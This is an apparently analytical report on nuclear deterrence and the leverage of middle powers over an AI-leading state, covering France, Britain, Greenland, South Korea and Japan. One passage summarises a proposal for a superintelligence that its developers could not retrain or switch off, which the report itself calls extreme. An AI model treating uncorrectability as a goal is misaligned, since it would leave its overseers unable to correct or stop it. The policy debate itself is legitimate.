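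France's doctrine of deterrence in all directions covered the United States without calling it a threat. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, interprets the doctrine as a refusal to subordinate French nuclear forces to any alliance. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) similarly describes de Gaulle's deterrent as a guarantee of political independence as well as protection for French territory.

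In 1967 France had no weapon that could do what Ailleret wanted. Its nuclear force consisted of Mirage IV bombers, which could not reach America and relied on refuelling tankers that France had bought from the United States. France's first missile submarine did not go on patrol until January 1972. Ailleret's article therefore described a future force and mattered at the time mainly as a political statement, less than two years after France had left NATO's integrated command.

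Ailleret died in an air crash on 9 March 1968, and Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August. His successor, General Michel Fourquet, wrote in 1969 about an enemy coming from the east. French planners later assumed that a Soviet attack on West Germany, Belgium or the Netherlands could threaten France's vital interests, the things it would use nuclear weapons to protect. According to Fayet (2026), the official view that those interests extend beyond French territory dates from the 1972 defence white paper.

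French presidents still avoid naming an enemy. In his March 2026 *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, Macron (2026) promised unrecoverable damage to "any adversary or any combination of adversaries" that struck France, and added that no state was powerful enough to escape it. He mentioned America's Golden Dome alongside Russian and Chinese missile defences. But he also thanked the United States for helping to protect Europe, and said France had been completely open with Washington while working on its new nuclear partnerships.

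### What nuclear weapons can deter in an ally

A nuclear threat is believable only if the state making it would rather carry it out than give in. Let L be the share of everything it values that it would lose by giving in, and r the chance that the ally would respond to a nuclear strike by destroying it. If the ally backs down whenever it does not retaliate, carrying out the threat makes sense only if

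L > r

Against the United States, r is close to 1, so only a loss close to national extinction would qualify. French doctrine allows for a single nuclear warning shot, which Macron described as a last chance to restore deterrence. A warning shot might provoke less retaliation than an attack on a city. If the United States would destroy France in response to only one warning shot in five, a loss of more than 20% would be enough.

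| What the ally does | What the middle power loses | Would a nuclear threat deter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invades | Its independence | Probably, if the weapons would get through |
| Seizes an overseas territory | A small part of its land and population | Doubtful, although France counts overseas territory among its vital interests |
| Demands land from a neighbour | Little directly | Probably not |
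| Imposes tariffs | Perhaps 1% of national income | No |
| Withholds its best AI | Little at first, a great deal over ten years | No, because no single year's loss is large enough |

Withholding AI could do more damage than anything else on this list except invasion. Suppose the American economy grew by 30% a year with the best AI and Britain's by 2% a year without it. America's economy, now about eight times the size of Britain's, would be about ninety times the size after ten years. Britain would then be nearly powerless against American pressure, but no single year without access would have been worth a nuclear war. By the time the accumulated loss was comparable to a military defeat, the United States might be able to stop Britain's missiles.

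Official policy also prevents France from bargaining with its nuclear weapons. The French defence ministry rejects their use for intimidation or coercion.

### What European leaders threatened over Greenland

Greenland is a semi-autonomous part of the Kingdom of Denmark, and the United States already has a military base there. President Trump renewed his demand that the United States own the island in January 2026, shortly after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Egmont Institute's *Navigating the Greenland Crisis* (2026), the Danish prime minister warned that any American military action against Greenland would effectively end NATO.

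France, Germany, Norway and Sweden sent small numbers of soldiers to Greenland. The Council on Foreign Relations explained that the four countries hoped to deter a sudden takeover, though they knew they would lose a war with the United States. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, wanted a larger European presence for a similar reason. The United States could still annex Greenland, but doing so would cause it much more political damage.

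Trump responded on 17 January by threatening an extra 10% tariff on eight European countries. The German broadcaster DW (2026) reported that he was targeting those that had sent troops. *How Europeans closed ranks to defend Greenland against Trump* (Liboreiro, 2026) reports that the tariff would last until Denmark sold the island. The European Union prepared retaliatory measures worth €93 billion, and the European Parliament held up a trade deal with Washington. France called for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a never-used law that allows retaliation across many parts of the economy. Within days Trump ruled out force and dropped the tariffs. In exchange he got a "framework deal" on Arctic security, negotiated with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. Neither man published the details.

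No European government publicly threatened to fight the United States, let alone use nuclear weapons. *Macron's nuclear warning* (Barone, 2026) interprets Macron's 15 January speech as a nuclear signal to Washington, while rating actual use as extremely unlikely. The transcript, *Discours du Président de la République à l'occasion des vœux aux Armées* (Macron, 2026), gives this reading little support. Macron said that France and its partners were ready to deter new aggressions, but he was describing their support for Ukraine. He also complained of a "new colonialism" without saying whose.

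Macron credited European pressure for Trump's retreat (Cook and McNeil, 2026, *Macron says Europe forced Trump to back down*). His claim is plausible but hard to prove, because Trump also gained a deal he could present as a success. Chatham House's *Trump’s Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026) noted that he had withdrawn the tariffs only "for now".

If the pressure worked, it was because Americans still needed European trade. The same €93 billion would matter a tenth as much to an AI leader whose economy had grown tenfold, and it might hardly matter if the leader's own machines made most of what it needed.

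### Using nuclear weapons to draw a patron in

A weaker state can also use nuclear weapons to get help from an ally. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this a catalytic posture. The state keeps a small arsenal and hints that it might use it so that a stronger ally steps in to prevent a nuclear war. Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog on nuclear policy, summarises Narang's argument that Israel, South Africa and Pakistan began this way. Narang thinks that Israel moved to a posture of assured retaliation after the 1991 Gulf War, though the blog describes this claim as less convincing.

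The best-known example comes from the Yom Kippur War. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, and within a day they had taken the east bank of the Suez Canal and much of the Golan Heights. Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, suggested that the country's existence was in danger. According to a long-standing rumour, Israel then readied its nuclear weapons to blackmail the United States into sending more help.

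*The Israeli "Nuclear Alert" of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) draws on almost a year of archival research and interviews with participants. It concludes that Israel probably took some steps to ready its nuclear weapons or the forces that would deliver them, but as a precaution, not a signal. American officials very likely received reports of this, but the reports did not significantly affect their decisions. They already knew that Israel might use nuclear weapons if it was about to be destroyed, and they did not believe the situation was that bad. Dayan probably also proposed preparing for a possible demonstration explosion, which Prime Minister Golda Meir and her colleagues rejected.

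A clearer signal may have come about ten days later, in response to Egypt's deployment of Scud missiles. According to sources that Colby and colleagues consider credible, Israel's chief of staff ordered a missile battery into the open, where Soviet satellites would probably notice it. But that signal was meant for the Soviet Union, Egypt's patron, rather than for an ally.

The case is therefore weak evidence that nuclear signals can force a patron to act, and an AI lead would weaken such signals further. In 1973 the United States had to worry that a nuclear war in the Middle East would draw in the Soviet Union. A patron that could disarm its rivals or intercept their missiles would worry less about that risk.

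Suppose a patron expects to lose 100 by helping its client and 80 from a regional nuclear war, and values the client's survival at 40. It helps, because 40 plus 80 is more than 100, but it would not help without the nuclear danger. An AI leader might expect to lose only 10 from such a war, and cheap drones might reduce its loss from helping to 20. It would then help a client it valued at 40 even if the client had no nuclear weapons, and abandon one it valued at 5 even if the client had them. Its decision would depend on how much it cared about the client.

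The AI leader could also remove the danger by disabling its client's weapons instead of fighting its client's war. If Israel keeps its warheads in a few storage sites that American intelligence has already located, signaling that it was moving them out might prompt the United States to disable them.

### The case for moving closer

If nuclear weapons give a middle power so little influence over a friendly AI leader, it may do better to earn the leader's protection. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI and geopolitics, argues in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) that if the United States and China share their best AI only with trusted partners, other countries will have to pick a patron. To be accepted, they must be so useful that the patron would lose a lot by cutting them off. They must also show that they can keep secrets, which in practice means secure data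 centres, strict export controls and protection against the theft of models.

An aligned country might gain AI for its companies and armed forces, early warning of new dangers and protection from the leader's missile defences. Missile defence would matter most to Japan and South Korea, because an interceptor over Tokyo would protect the city without an American president having to risk a nuclear war. These countries would also give up less than France by aligning, since they have no independent nuclear deterrent.

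Staying close to the leader does not guarantee access to its AI. The American order of June 2026 that withdrew Anthropic's newest models from foreign nationals also applied to citizens of allied countries. Nor does closeness guarantee that the leader will respect an ally's territory. Denmark was a founding member of NATO and had hosted an American base in Greenland for decades, but Trump still wanted to take the island. One of his reasons was its military value, which ought to have made Denmark a favoured ally.

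An ally that supplies scientists, translators or intelligence analysts may also become less useful if the leader's AI can do their work. Bases, ports and radar sites in countries such as Norway will probably keep their value for longer, because it depends on location, which AI cannot change. Leicht also worries that countries might choose the wrong patron. A government might accept cheaper Chinese AI and later discover that it needs the restricted American models for its defence.

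### Backing the leader while keeping a way out

A 2026 proposal from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change the world, would have middle powers help the United States on certain conditions. Its author expects American companies to build superintelligence first, perhaps leaving the United States with 99% of world output. But the United States can't be sure of beating China, so it needs its allies' chips, markets and diplomatic support. Under the proposal, these allies would demand the same commercial access to AI as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

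The author thinks that access alone might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI has to be combined with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If competition between AI companies keeps prices down, much of the gain should go to these businesses and workers.

If Washington refuses, the only real alternative, according to the Forethought paper, is China. Middle powers should be willing to sell China chips and chipmaking equipment instead of supplying the United States, and should build the relationship early enough for the threat to be believable. They could also host American data centres, buy stakes in AI companies in return for guaranteed access, and insist on a means of disabling American data centres if Washington broke the agreement.

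If all this failed, they would demand that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Under this proposal, middle powers would preserve a second-strike capability mainly to give this last demand more force.

The paper acknowledges that a binding commitment of this kind would be extreme. The United States would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger replacement. Other countries would also have to check that no group of people or machines could overpower it, which the paper compares to predicting who would win a civil war. A gradual handover of control is more realistic, but then no one could tell exactly when the promise became binding.

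The threat to switch to China is the weakest part of the plan. Japan and South Korea make many of the materials and memory chips that AI needs, but they rely on American protection partly against China, so they would be threatening to arm a country they fear. China could also withhold its AI later, and its best models are some months behind American ones. Buying shares in AI companies would not solve the problem, because a government order can override a company's promises to its investors.

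The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea dominate important parts of the chip supply chain, but Britain and France have the nuclear weapons. A reader of the proposal asked whether middle powers would stay together or make separate deals with Washington. If four suppliers each had an independent 80% chance of holding firm, there would be a 41% chance that all four did.

The plan would be particularly risky for Britain, because threatening to move towards China would provoke the United States, which services Britain's missiles. France could make such a threat more safely. The paper also lists more general drawbacks, since a world with several strong powers could have more wars and more reckless races to develop dangerous technology.

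The nuclear part of the plan is also difficult to time. Before the United States has a decisive advantage, French nuclear weapons could still get through its defenses, but few would believe a threat to use them over how an American company trains its models. By the time American domination is close enough to make the threat believable, American sensors and interceptors may already have made the French force unreliable. The author accepts that middle powers will have less leverage the longer they wait, and wants them to press now for smaller commitments, such as military AI that complies with international law and openness about the rules governing AI in the American government.

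France's habit of naming no enemy suits this situation better than an open threat. Missiles from a French submarine in the Atlantic can already reach Washington, and Macron has deliberately left France's vital interests undefined. An American president considering an attempt to dominate Europe permanently could not be sure that France would treat the attempt as only a commercial dispute. France could create that doubt without accusing an ally or giving up American AI, but it would have to keep improving its missiles and submarines against American technology as well as Russian.

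## British and French nuclear protection for the rest of Europe

In 1962 Britain assigned its future missile submarines to NATO, and in March 2026 President Macron offered France's neighbours a closer link to French nuclear weapons. Both governments mainly want to deter Russia and worry that the United States will do less to protect Europe. A promise that is enough to deter Russia could still fail to deter a state with a decisive AI advantage.

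### Why a promise to an ally is harder to believe

A country facing conquest has little left to lose by firing its nuclear weapons, but a country that fires them to defend an ally puts its own intact cities at risk. De Gaulle doubted that an American president would take that risk for Paris, and France now asks Poles and Germans to believe that its president might take it for Warsaw or Berlin. French officials answer that their neighbours' security matters far more to France than to the United States, according to Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

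A promise of nuclear protection can deter an attacker who thinks it is probably empty. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, later wrote that 5% credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but reassuring the Europeans took 95%. Suppose a Russian leader counts the conquest of a small neighbour as a gain of 1 and the destruction of several large Russian cities as a loss of 50. The invasion is no longer worthwhile if the chance of losing the cities exceeds 2%.

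A guarantor can make its promise more believable by stationing soldiers on an ally's territory. Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that the small American garrison in West Berlin could not stop the Soviet army, but Washington could hardly ignore its soldiers' deaths. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* points out that France does not have enough troops to copy the American presence in Europe.

A guarantor can also prepare a limited strike, such as France's single nuclear warning shot, which can be worth risking when the stakes don't justify an all-out attack.

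Consultation does more to reassure Healey's nervous Europeans than to deter the enemy. Allies who know how the guarantor would decide, and can reach its leader in a crisis, have less reason to look for protection elsewhere. Joint exercises show that the forces can do what the government promises. They also tie the participants together, because an enemy would probably blame any country whose fighters escorted a nuclear strike.

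The United States has long tried to make its promises to defend allies more believable through damage limitation, which means destroying or intercepting enough of an enemy's weapons to reduce the harm to itself in a nuclear war. France rejects this approach, and its nuclear force is too small for it anyway. A state with a decisive AI advantage could be far better at damage limitation than any state has been.

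### Northwood

France and Britain have said since 1995 that they cannot imagine a threat to one's vital interests that would not also threaten the other's. On 10 July 2025 Macron and Prime Minister Keir Starmer went further in the UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025), agreeing that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated. They also agreed that any extreme threat to Europe would "prompt a response by our two nations", but did not say that the response would be nuclear.

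IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025) notes that before the declaration, Britain had never publicly considered coordinating its nuclear forces with any country except the United States, and France had never publicly said that it could coordinate its own with anyone. British ministers later told the UK Parliament that an enemy could face the "combined strength" of both forces.

The Northwood Declaration created a Nuclear Steering Group, run by the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office. The group first met in Paris on 10 December 2025. British officials also became the first foreign officials to watch Operation Poker, France's regular rehearsal of a nuclear air raid, according to the UK government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration* (2025).

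### Macron's speech at Île Longue

On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base near Brest, Macron said that he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads and that France would no longer publish the total. He cited improving missile defences, the rise of regional powers, possible cooperation between adversaries and the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS calls it the first increase since 1992. The French stockpile had fallen from more than 540 warheads to about 290, just under the ceiling of 300 that Nicolas Sarkozy set in 2008.

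Macron did not say how many new warheads France would produce or when. *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) reports that the defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, spoke of producing them by about 2030. France has dismantled the plants that made its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, so it will have to recycle material from warheads it retired after the Cold War. It has announced no extra submarines or aircraft, but the new warheads could fill empty places on submarine missiles or arm more cruise missiles.

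Analysts think that an M51 missile can carry up to six warheads. Filling all 48 missiles would then take 288 warheads, about 48 more than France has for them now, and each submarine would carry 96 instead of roughly 80. Against defences that stopped 99 warheads in 100, a submarine that survived and received its orders would have a 62% chance of getting at least one through, a modest increase from 55%.

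The speech's other main announcement was *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. Partner countries can join French nuclear exercises and support French nuclear operations with conventional forces, and may also host part of France's nuclear air force. Macron said that spreading the aircraft across Europe would complicate an enemy's planning, and compared them to submarines hiding in the ocean. Ifri, a French think tank, explains that the French wording allows such deployments only in a crisis, a restriction missing from the English translation. According to Fayet, a Rafale might stand on alert with a nuclear weapon at an ally's base, but France would not store weapons there permanently.

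In return, Macron wants the partners to help build early-warning satellites and radars, air defences and long-range conventional missiles. European warning satellites would be especially useful if the United States became unreliable. Fayet cautions that the satellite project has barely started and that the joint missile project has produced little more than letters of intent.

Macron also said that the French president alone will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that France will plan and carry out any strike and define its vital interests itself. He offered no guarantee "in the strict sense", arguing that a rigid one would lower the threshold for nuclear war and make French behaviour easier to predict. The Ministère des Armées' *La dissuasion nucléaire française* adds that France's vital interests in Europe are not confined to the countries that join. France could therefore respond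 with nuclear weapons to an attack on Estonia, which has not joined, and might not do so if a partner were attacked.

### What the partners want

In the speech, Macron named Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark as partners. Norway and Finland joined later. The table combines reports by Fayet, Meduza, Höller (*Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*, 2026) and RTL (*Dissuasion nucléaire avancée*, 2026).

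| Country | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Germany | Leading continental partner; calls the plan a supplement to NATO's nuclear sharing |
| Netherlands, Belgium | Partners that still host American nuclear bombs |
| Poland, Greece | Partners since March |
| Sweden, Denmark | Partners since March; both stressed that France was not replacing the American deterrent |
| Norway | Joined by June; its foreign minister said France had consulted him only just before the March speech |
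| Finland | Joined on 14 September; does not want nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime |
| Italy | Declined |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Outside, although the Latvian and Lithuanian presidents discussed the offer |

Germany has done the most to cooperate with France on nuclear deterrence. In July, French Rafales refuelled in flight alongside German Eurofighters, and a nuclear-capable Rafale visited the air base at Nörvenich, near Cologne. Chancellor Friedrich Merz confirmed that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise. These steps came shortly after the two countries' joint fighter project collapsed, which suggests that the German government values nuclear cooperation enough to keep it separate from industrial disputes.

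Poland already wanted to be included before Macron made his offer. After Northwood, the Polish Institute of International Affairs urged Britain and France to hold nuclear exercises with non-nuclear countries such as Poland (*France, UK to Coordinate on Nuclear Deterrence*). The Baltic states are the most exposed to Russia and have the weakest formal link to the plan.

The British and French air forces held their first joint nuclear exercise, called Rummy, on 20 and 21 October. Rafales took off from Saint-Dizier in eastern France and simulated a nuclear strike over the Mediterranean, with British Typhoons as escorts. The aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026). An analyst quoted by Ruitenberg (2026), in *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*, called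 the exercise a revolution for an air force branch that had worked alone since the 1960s. British escorts also help because France has only about 50 nuclear-capable Rafales and would rather not use some of them to protect the others.

### Opposition in France

Before the speech, some French politicians had accused Macron of planning to sell or give away the deterrent. Most became calmer once he ruled out sharing the decision to use it. Bruno Retailleau, leader of the conservative Republicans, said he was reassured on the essentials. Marine Le Pen and Jordan Bardella of the far-right National Rally accepted the main principles but criticised the plan as unclear. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, promised a careful analysis and asked for a parliamentary debate. An article republished by the anti-nuclear campaign ICAN France (2026) also objected that Macron had changed strategy without such a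 debate.

Macron cannot run in the presidential election due in spring 2027, and his successor could easily drop the plan, since no treaty obliges France to continue it. Fayet expects forward deterrence to last only if it produces results that can survive a change in French foreign policy. The exercises and regular contacts between officials would make a reversal more awkward, but France has not promised to keep deploying aircraft.

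### Is the offer enough against Russia?

Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed a larger European contribution but doubted that France could provide a nuclear umbrella for the continent, because France had built its force to defend itself. American analysts also criticise the lack of short-range nuclear weapons. If Russia used one small nuclear weapon against a Polish airfield, France could fire its single warning shot, but it would have no option between that and a massive strike. Russia has more than a thousand shorter-range warheads. Britain plans to fill part of the gap with aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, which it could use only with Washington's permission.

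The command arrangements have critics too. France holds separate talks with each partner, and military officials told the Wall Street Journal that defence ministries had to call one another often to keep up. *The Archipelago and the Umbrella* (Stokes 2026), a former NATO official's analysis for CSIS, identifies the main dangers as confused signals to Russia, friction over bases and new worries about the American guarantee. France also stays outside NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where the other allies discuss nuclear policy. But the United States does not let its allies decide on nuclear use either, so French secrecy is less unusual than it may seem.

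The options Britain and France lack matter more than their total number of warheads. Freedman's judgement that either force could survive a Russian first strike and do massive damage still holds, and even a small fear of French or British retaliation would deter a Russian leader from a full invasion. A limited attack on a Baltic border town is harder to deter because, although Russia would gain little, France and Britain would also lose little by doing nothing. American forces in Europe currently cover much of that gap. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the French plan depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continuing.

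### What an AI leader's defences would do to the promise

Russia is not an AI leader, and today it cannot reliably find British or French submarines or intercept their missiles. China, or a hostile United States, might one day be able to. That ability to limit the damage from retaliation would weaken the promise to protect allies.

The attacker would have less to fear. In the earlier example, the invasion was worthwhile if the chance of losing several cities was below 2%. That chance is the probability that the guarantor fires multiplied by the probability that at least one warhead lands. As the second probability falls, the attacker is deterred only if it thinks the guarantor is far more likely to fire.

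The guarantor would also have less reason to fire. Let v be the share of everything it values that it would lose if its ally fell, r the chance that the attacker destroys it in return, and P the chance that a warhead lands. Suppose that the attacker gives up only if a warhead lands, and is equally likely to retaliate either way. Holding back costs v. Firing costs r + (1 − r)(1 − P)v on average, because the guarantor may be destroyed and, if it is not, may lose the ally anyway. Firing makes sense only if

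v > r ÷ (1 − (1 − r)(1 − P))

The table uses the odds of retaliation worked out earlier for a single submarine with 40 warheads, and sets r at 20%.

| Case | Chance that a warhead lands (P) | Chance of firing that would deter the attacker | Loss that would justify firing (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine safe, good defences | 84% | 2.4% | 23% |
| Submarine safe, excellent defences | 28% | 7% | 47% |
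| Submarine probably found, good defences | 4% | 45% | 85% |

In the bottom row, the attacker must believe there is almost a 50% chance that France will fire, but France has a reason to fire only if losing the ally would be almost as bad as losing France. The real gap would probably be wider, because a leader that no longer feared the rest of the French force would be more willing to retaliate, which would raise r.

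France could still plausibly fire to save itself, since it would lose nearly everything if conquered. Its promise to protect its neighbours would therefore fail before its own deterrent did. Partners that noticed might give in to the leading AI state or want nuclear weapons of their own, which Macron's plan is partly meant to prevent, as Chatham House notes.

How much France would lose depends on how the leading state attacked Europe. If it tried to conquer the whole continent, France would be next, and v might come close to 100%. Macron asked in his speech whether France's closest partners could face destruction without its own vital interests being affected. A patient leading state would avoid raising that question by taking one port or one small country at a time.

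Russia might also acquire some of these defences from China, on which it depends heavily because of its war in Ukraine. If Chinese AI improved the defences around Moscow but didn't help Russia find submarines, France and Britain would move from the top row of the table to the middle one. More warheads and better decoys would help in that case, so the French increase makes most sense as a response to this danger.

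### Two forces instead of one

NATO has argued since 1974 that independent British and French forces strengthen its deterrence. Suppose an attacker thinks that its defences are excellent and that Paris and London each have a 5% chance of firing on behalf of Poland. With one guarantor, its chance of losing cities is 1.4%, below the 2% at which the invasion stops being worthwhile. With two that decide independently, the chance is 2.8%, above that threshold.

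Closer coordination need not undermine this. If the two governments decided together, so that both fired or neither did, the chance of a strike would still be about 2.4%. It could fall below 1.4% if each needed the other's consent, since either could block a strike. British ministers want to strengthen the two countries' ability to make joint decisions, but both governments should keep the right to act alone, as they say they will.

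If an attacker could probably find the submarines, even two independent guarantors would expose it to a risk of less than half a percent, but they would still make the first strike harder. An attacker that disarmed only France would risk British retaliation, so it would need to hit both forces within minutes. If disarming each took 50 steps and every step worked 99% of the time, the chance of success would fall from 61% against one country to 37% against both. British and French boats make different sounds, leave from different ports and carry different missiles. An attacker would also have to interfere with two unrelated command systems.

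A breakthrough in detecting submarines would probably threaten both navies at once, so the combined force is less secure than these odds suggest. The two governments can reduce this shared risk. OSW's *France and the United Kingdom* (2025) expects their coordination to cover submarine deployments. They could agree to patrol in different oceans, or France could send out a second boat when British repairs ran late. The second boat would keep more weapons at sea, though only a French president could order it to fire.

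Moving Rafales abroad would add another kind of target. France's nuclear air force normally operates from three bases, at Saint-Dizier, Istres and Avord. If it could also use two airfields in each of the ten partner countries, an attacker would have to watch 23 bases. An AI leader with good satellites could do that easily, but it would also have to destroy them all before the aircraft took off. Since France plans to move the aircraft only in a crisis, an AI leader might take the movement as a reason to strike early.

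Little of this would work against the United States. American troops in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands could watch French aircraft arrive, and Britain depends on American companies to service its missiles. Denmark joined the French plan less than two months after President Trump threatened it over Greenland, but none of the partners has suggested using forward deterrence against the United States. Most of them joined on the understanding that the American guarantee would remain.

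## Whether South Korea and Japan would build nuclear weapons

If South Korea and Japan stopped believing the American promise to defend them, their main alternative would be to build their own nuclear weapons, which both have the industry to do. France's European partners could turn to France or Britain, but South Korea and Japan's nuclear-armed neighbours are North Korea, China and Russia, the countries they want to deter.

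### What a country needs besides reactors

A country with nuclear latency has no nuclear weapons but has the materials, skills and industry to build them quickly. Latency is a matter of degree. A civil nuclear industry supplies part of what a weapons programme needs, and acquiring the rest can take much longer than making the first bomb.

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, is usually the first obstacle. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civil nuclear plants, counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Plutonium forms in the fuel of any power reactor, but a country has to separate it chemically in a heavily shielded plant, a process called reprocessing. The other route is to enrich uranium. Enriching it for a power station already takes more than two-thirds of the work of making it weapon-grade, so a country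 with a commercial enrichment plant has a long head start.

Engineers then have to turn the material into a warhead small enough for a missile, and either test it or rely on simulations. The weapons also have to be based somewhere safe from attack. Britain and France each took more than a decade after their first nuclear test to put a missile submarine on patrol.

| Stage | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
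| Fissile material | Large stocks of spent reactor fuel, but no commercial plant to reprocess it or enrich uranium | About 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it abroad; an enrichment plant |
| Warhead | No known design | No known design |
| Delivery | Ballistic missiles on land and on submarines | Cruise missiles; solid-fuel space rockets that engineers could adapt |
| Protected basing | Diesel-electric submarines with missile tubes; a nuclear-powered one planned for the late 2030s | Diesel-electric submarines without ballistic missiles |

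### How long it would take

President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that South Korea could build its own bomb "in a short period of time", a remark Cha (2024) quotes in *Eyes Wide Open*. In 2017, Suh Kune-yull, a nuclear engineer at Seoul National University, had estimated that it would take six months. He assumed the government would put all its resources into the task, and he was estimating the time to build a weapon, not a force that could survive an attack. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thinks such estimates leave out most of the work. South Korea would first have to build a reprocessing plant, and it has no obvious place to test a bomb.

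The most detailed estimate for Japan comes from an internal government paper that the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported in 2006. According to the paper, a prototype warhead would take at least three to five years, several hundred engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen, assuming that Japan built a new reactor to make purer plutonium. People who think Japan could do it within a year usually assume that it would use the plutonium it already has.

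Japan's plutonium comes from ordinary power reactors and contains a lot of plutonium-240, whose stray neutrons can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. A bomb would still be possible, and the United States tested one made with lower-grade plutonium in 1962. By the IAEA's measure, the 44 tonnes that Japan owned at the end of 2024 would make about 5,500 bombs. Less than 9 tonnes were in Japan, enough for about 1,000. The rest were in Britain and France, which would be very unlikely to ship it to a country that had just announced a weapons programme.

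Whether Japan accumulated this plutonium on purpose is contested. *Dynamic institutionalization*, a study of the country's nuclear industry, argues that it did not, and that bureaucratic habits and commitments kept the fuel programme going. Japan's intentions matter less to its neighbours than the stock itself, which would shorten any future weapons programme.

Neither South Korea nor Japan could have a secure nuclear force within a few years. South Korea might build one faster than Britain and France did, because it already has missiles and submarines to carry them.

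### What South Koreans say they want

Large majorities of South Koreans favour a national bomb, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. The last row of the table is a survey of officials, academics, legislators and business leaders by CSIS, an American think tank, reported in Dang's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026). The other surveys come from the Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026), the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI, 2026) and Gallup Korea. Kim Da-un's *우리나라도 핵무장 해야* ("Our Country Should Have Nuclear Weapons Too", 2026) lists Gallup's answer options.

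| Survey | What respondents had to consider | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Asan, February 2026 | A South Korean bomb, with no cost mentioned | 80% |
| Asan, February 2026 | The same, if it brought international sanctions | 63% |
| Asan, February 2026 | The same, if American troops left | 52% |
| KEI, published April 2026 | A South Korean bomb if North Korea's nuclear build-up continued | 68% |
| Gallup Korea, August 2026 | The argument that South Korea should possess nuclear weapons | 65% |
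| CSIS, June 2026 | A South Korean bomb (elites only) | About 25% |

Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* describes a similar 2024 survey of elites, in which 34% favoured nuclear weapons. Opponents mainly cited sanctions, international condemnation and damage to the country's reputation. Elites would have to run the country under sanctions, so their opinion is probably a better guide to policy than the public's.

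The Gallup respondents were not especially afraid of North Korea. Seven in ten thought South Korea had the stronger armed forces, and 39% thought the North might really start a war. Support for a bomb may come as much from a desire for status and independence as from fear.

According to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026), 78% of the conservative People Power Party's supporters and 60% of the governing Democratic Party's supporters wanted nuclear weapons. President Lee Jae Myung, a Democrat, opposes them and has warned that a trading country could not bear the sanctions. Conservative politicians are more favorable but usually don't promise to build a bomb. Kim Moon-soo, their presidential candidate in 2025, wanted South Korea to gain the right to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, which would have moved it closer to a weapon without breaking any treaty.

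### Fuel, enrichment and submarines

Lee's government is pursuing some of the same things for civil and naval purposes. At their October 2025 summit, President Trump backed South Korean uranium enrichment, reprocessing and nuclear-powered submarines. A senior American delegation visited Seoul in June 2026 to open formal talks on carrying out the agreements (Park, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, 2026). The two presidents discussed all three projects again in September, according to the Turkish report *Güney Kore ve ABD’den kritik görüşme* (Sabah, 2026).

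The submarines are furthest along. On 6 November South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a plan to start the programme in 2027, launch the first boat in the mid-2030s and deploy it later that decade. The approval covers only that boat, which would carry conventional weapons. Bahk (2026) reports in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* that South Korea and the United States have held only one vice-ministerial meeting on the fuel and have no deal. Britain needs four submarines to keep one at sea, so a single boat would not give South Korea a continuous deterrent even if it someday carried nuclear missiles.

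Eliot Kang, a former American official responsible for non-proliferation, warned in June that talk of a South Korean bomb could complicate negotiations over nuclear-powered submarines (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Democrats, many of whom are wary of spreading nuclear technology, won both houses of Congress in November. The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026) reports that 58% of Americans back the submarines and 71% oppose a South Korean bomb.

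### Japan's third principle

In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō stated Japan's three non-nuclear principles, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. The principles are policy, not law, although a 1955 act limits nuclear energy to peaceful uses. Japanese governments have long held that the constitution would allow a minimal nuclear force. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, the government commissioned secret studies of a Japanese bomb and concluded that building one would do too much damage to Japan's foreign relations.

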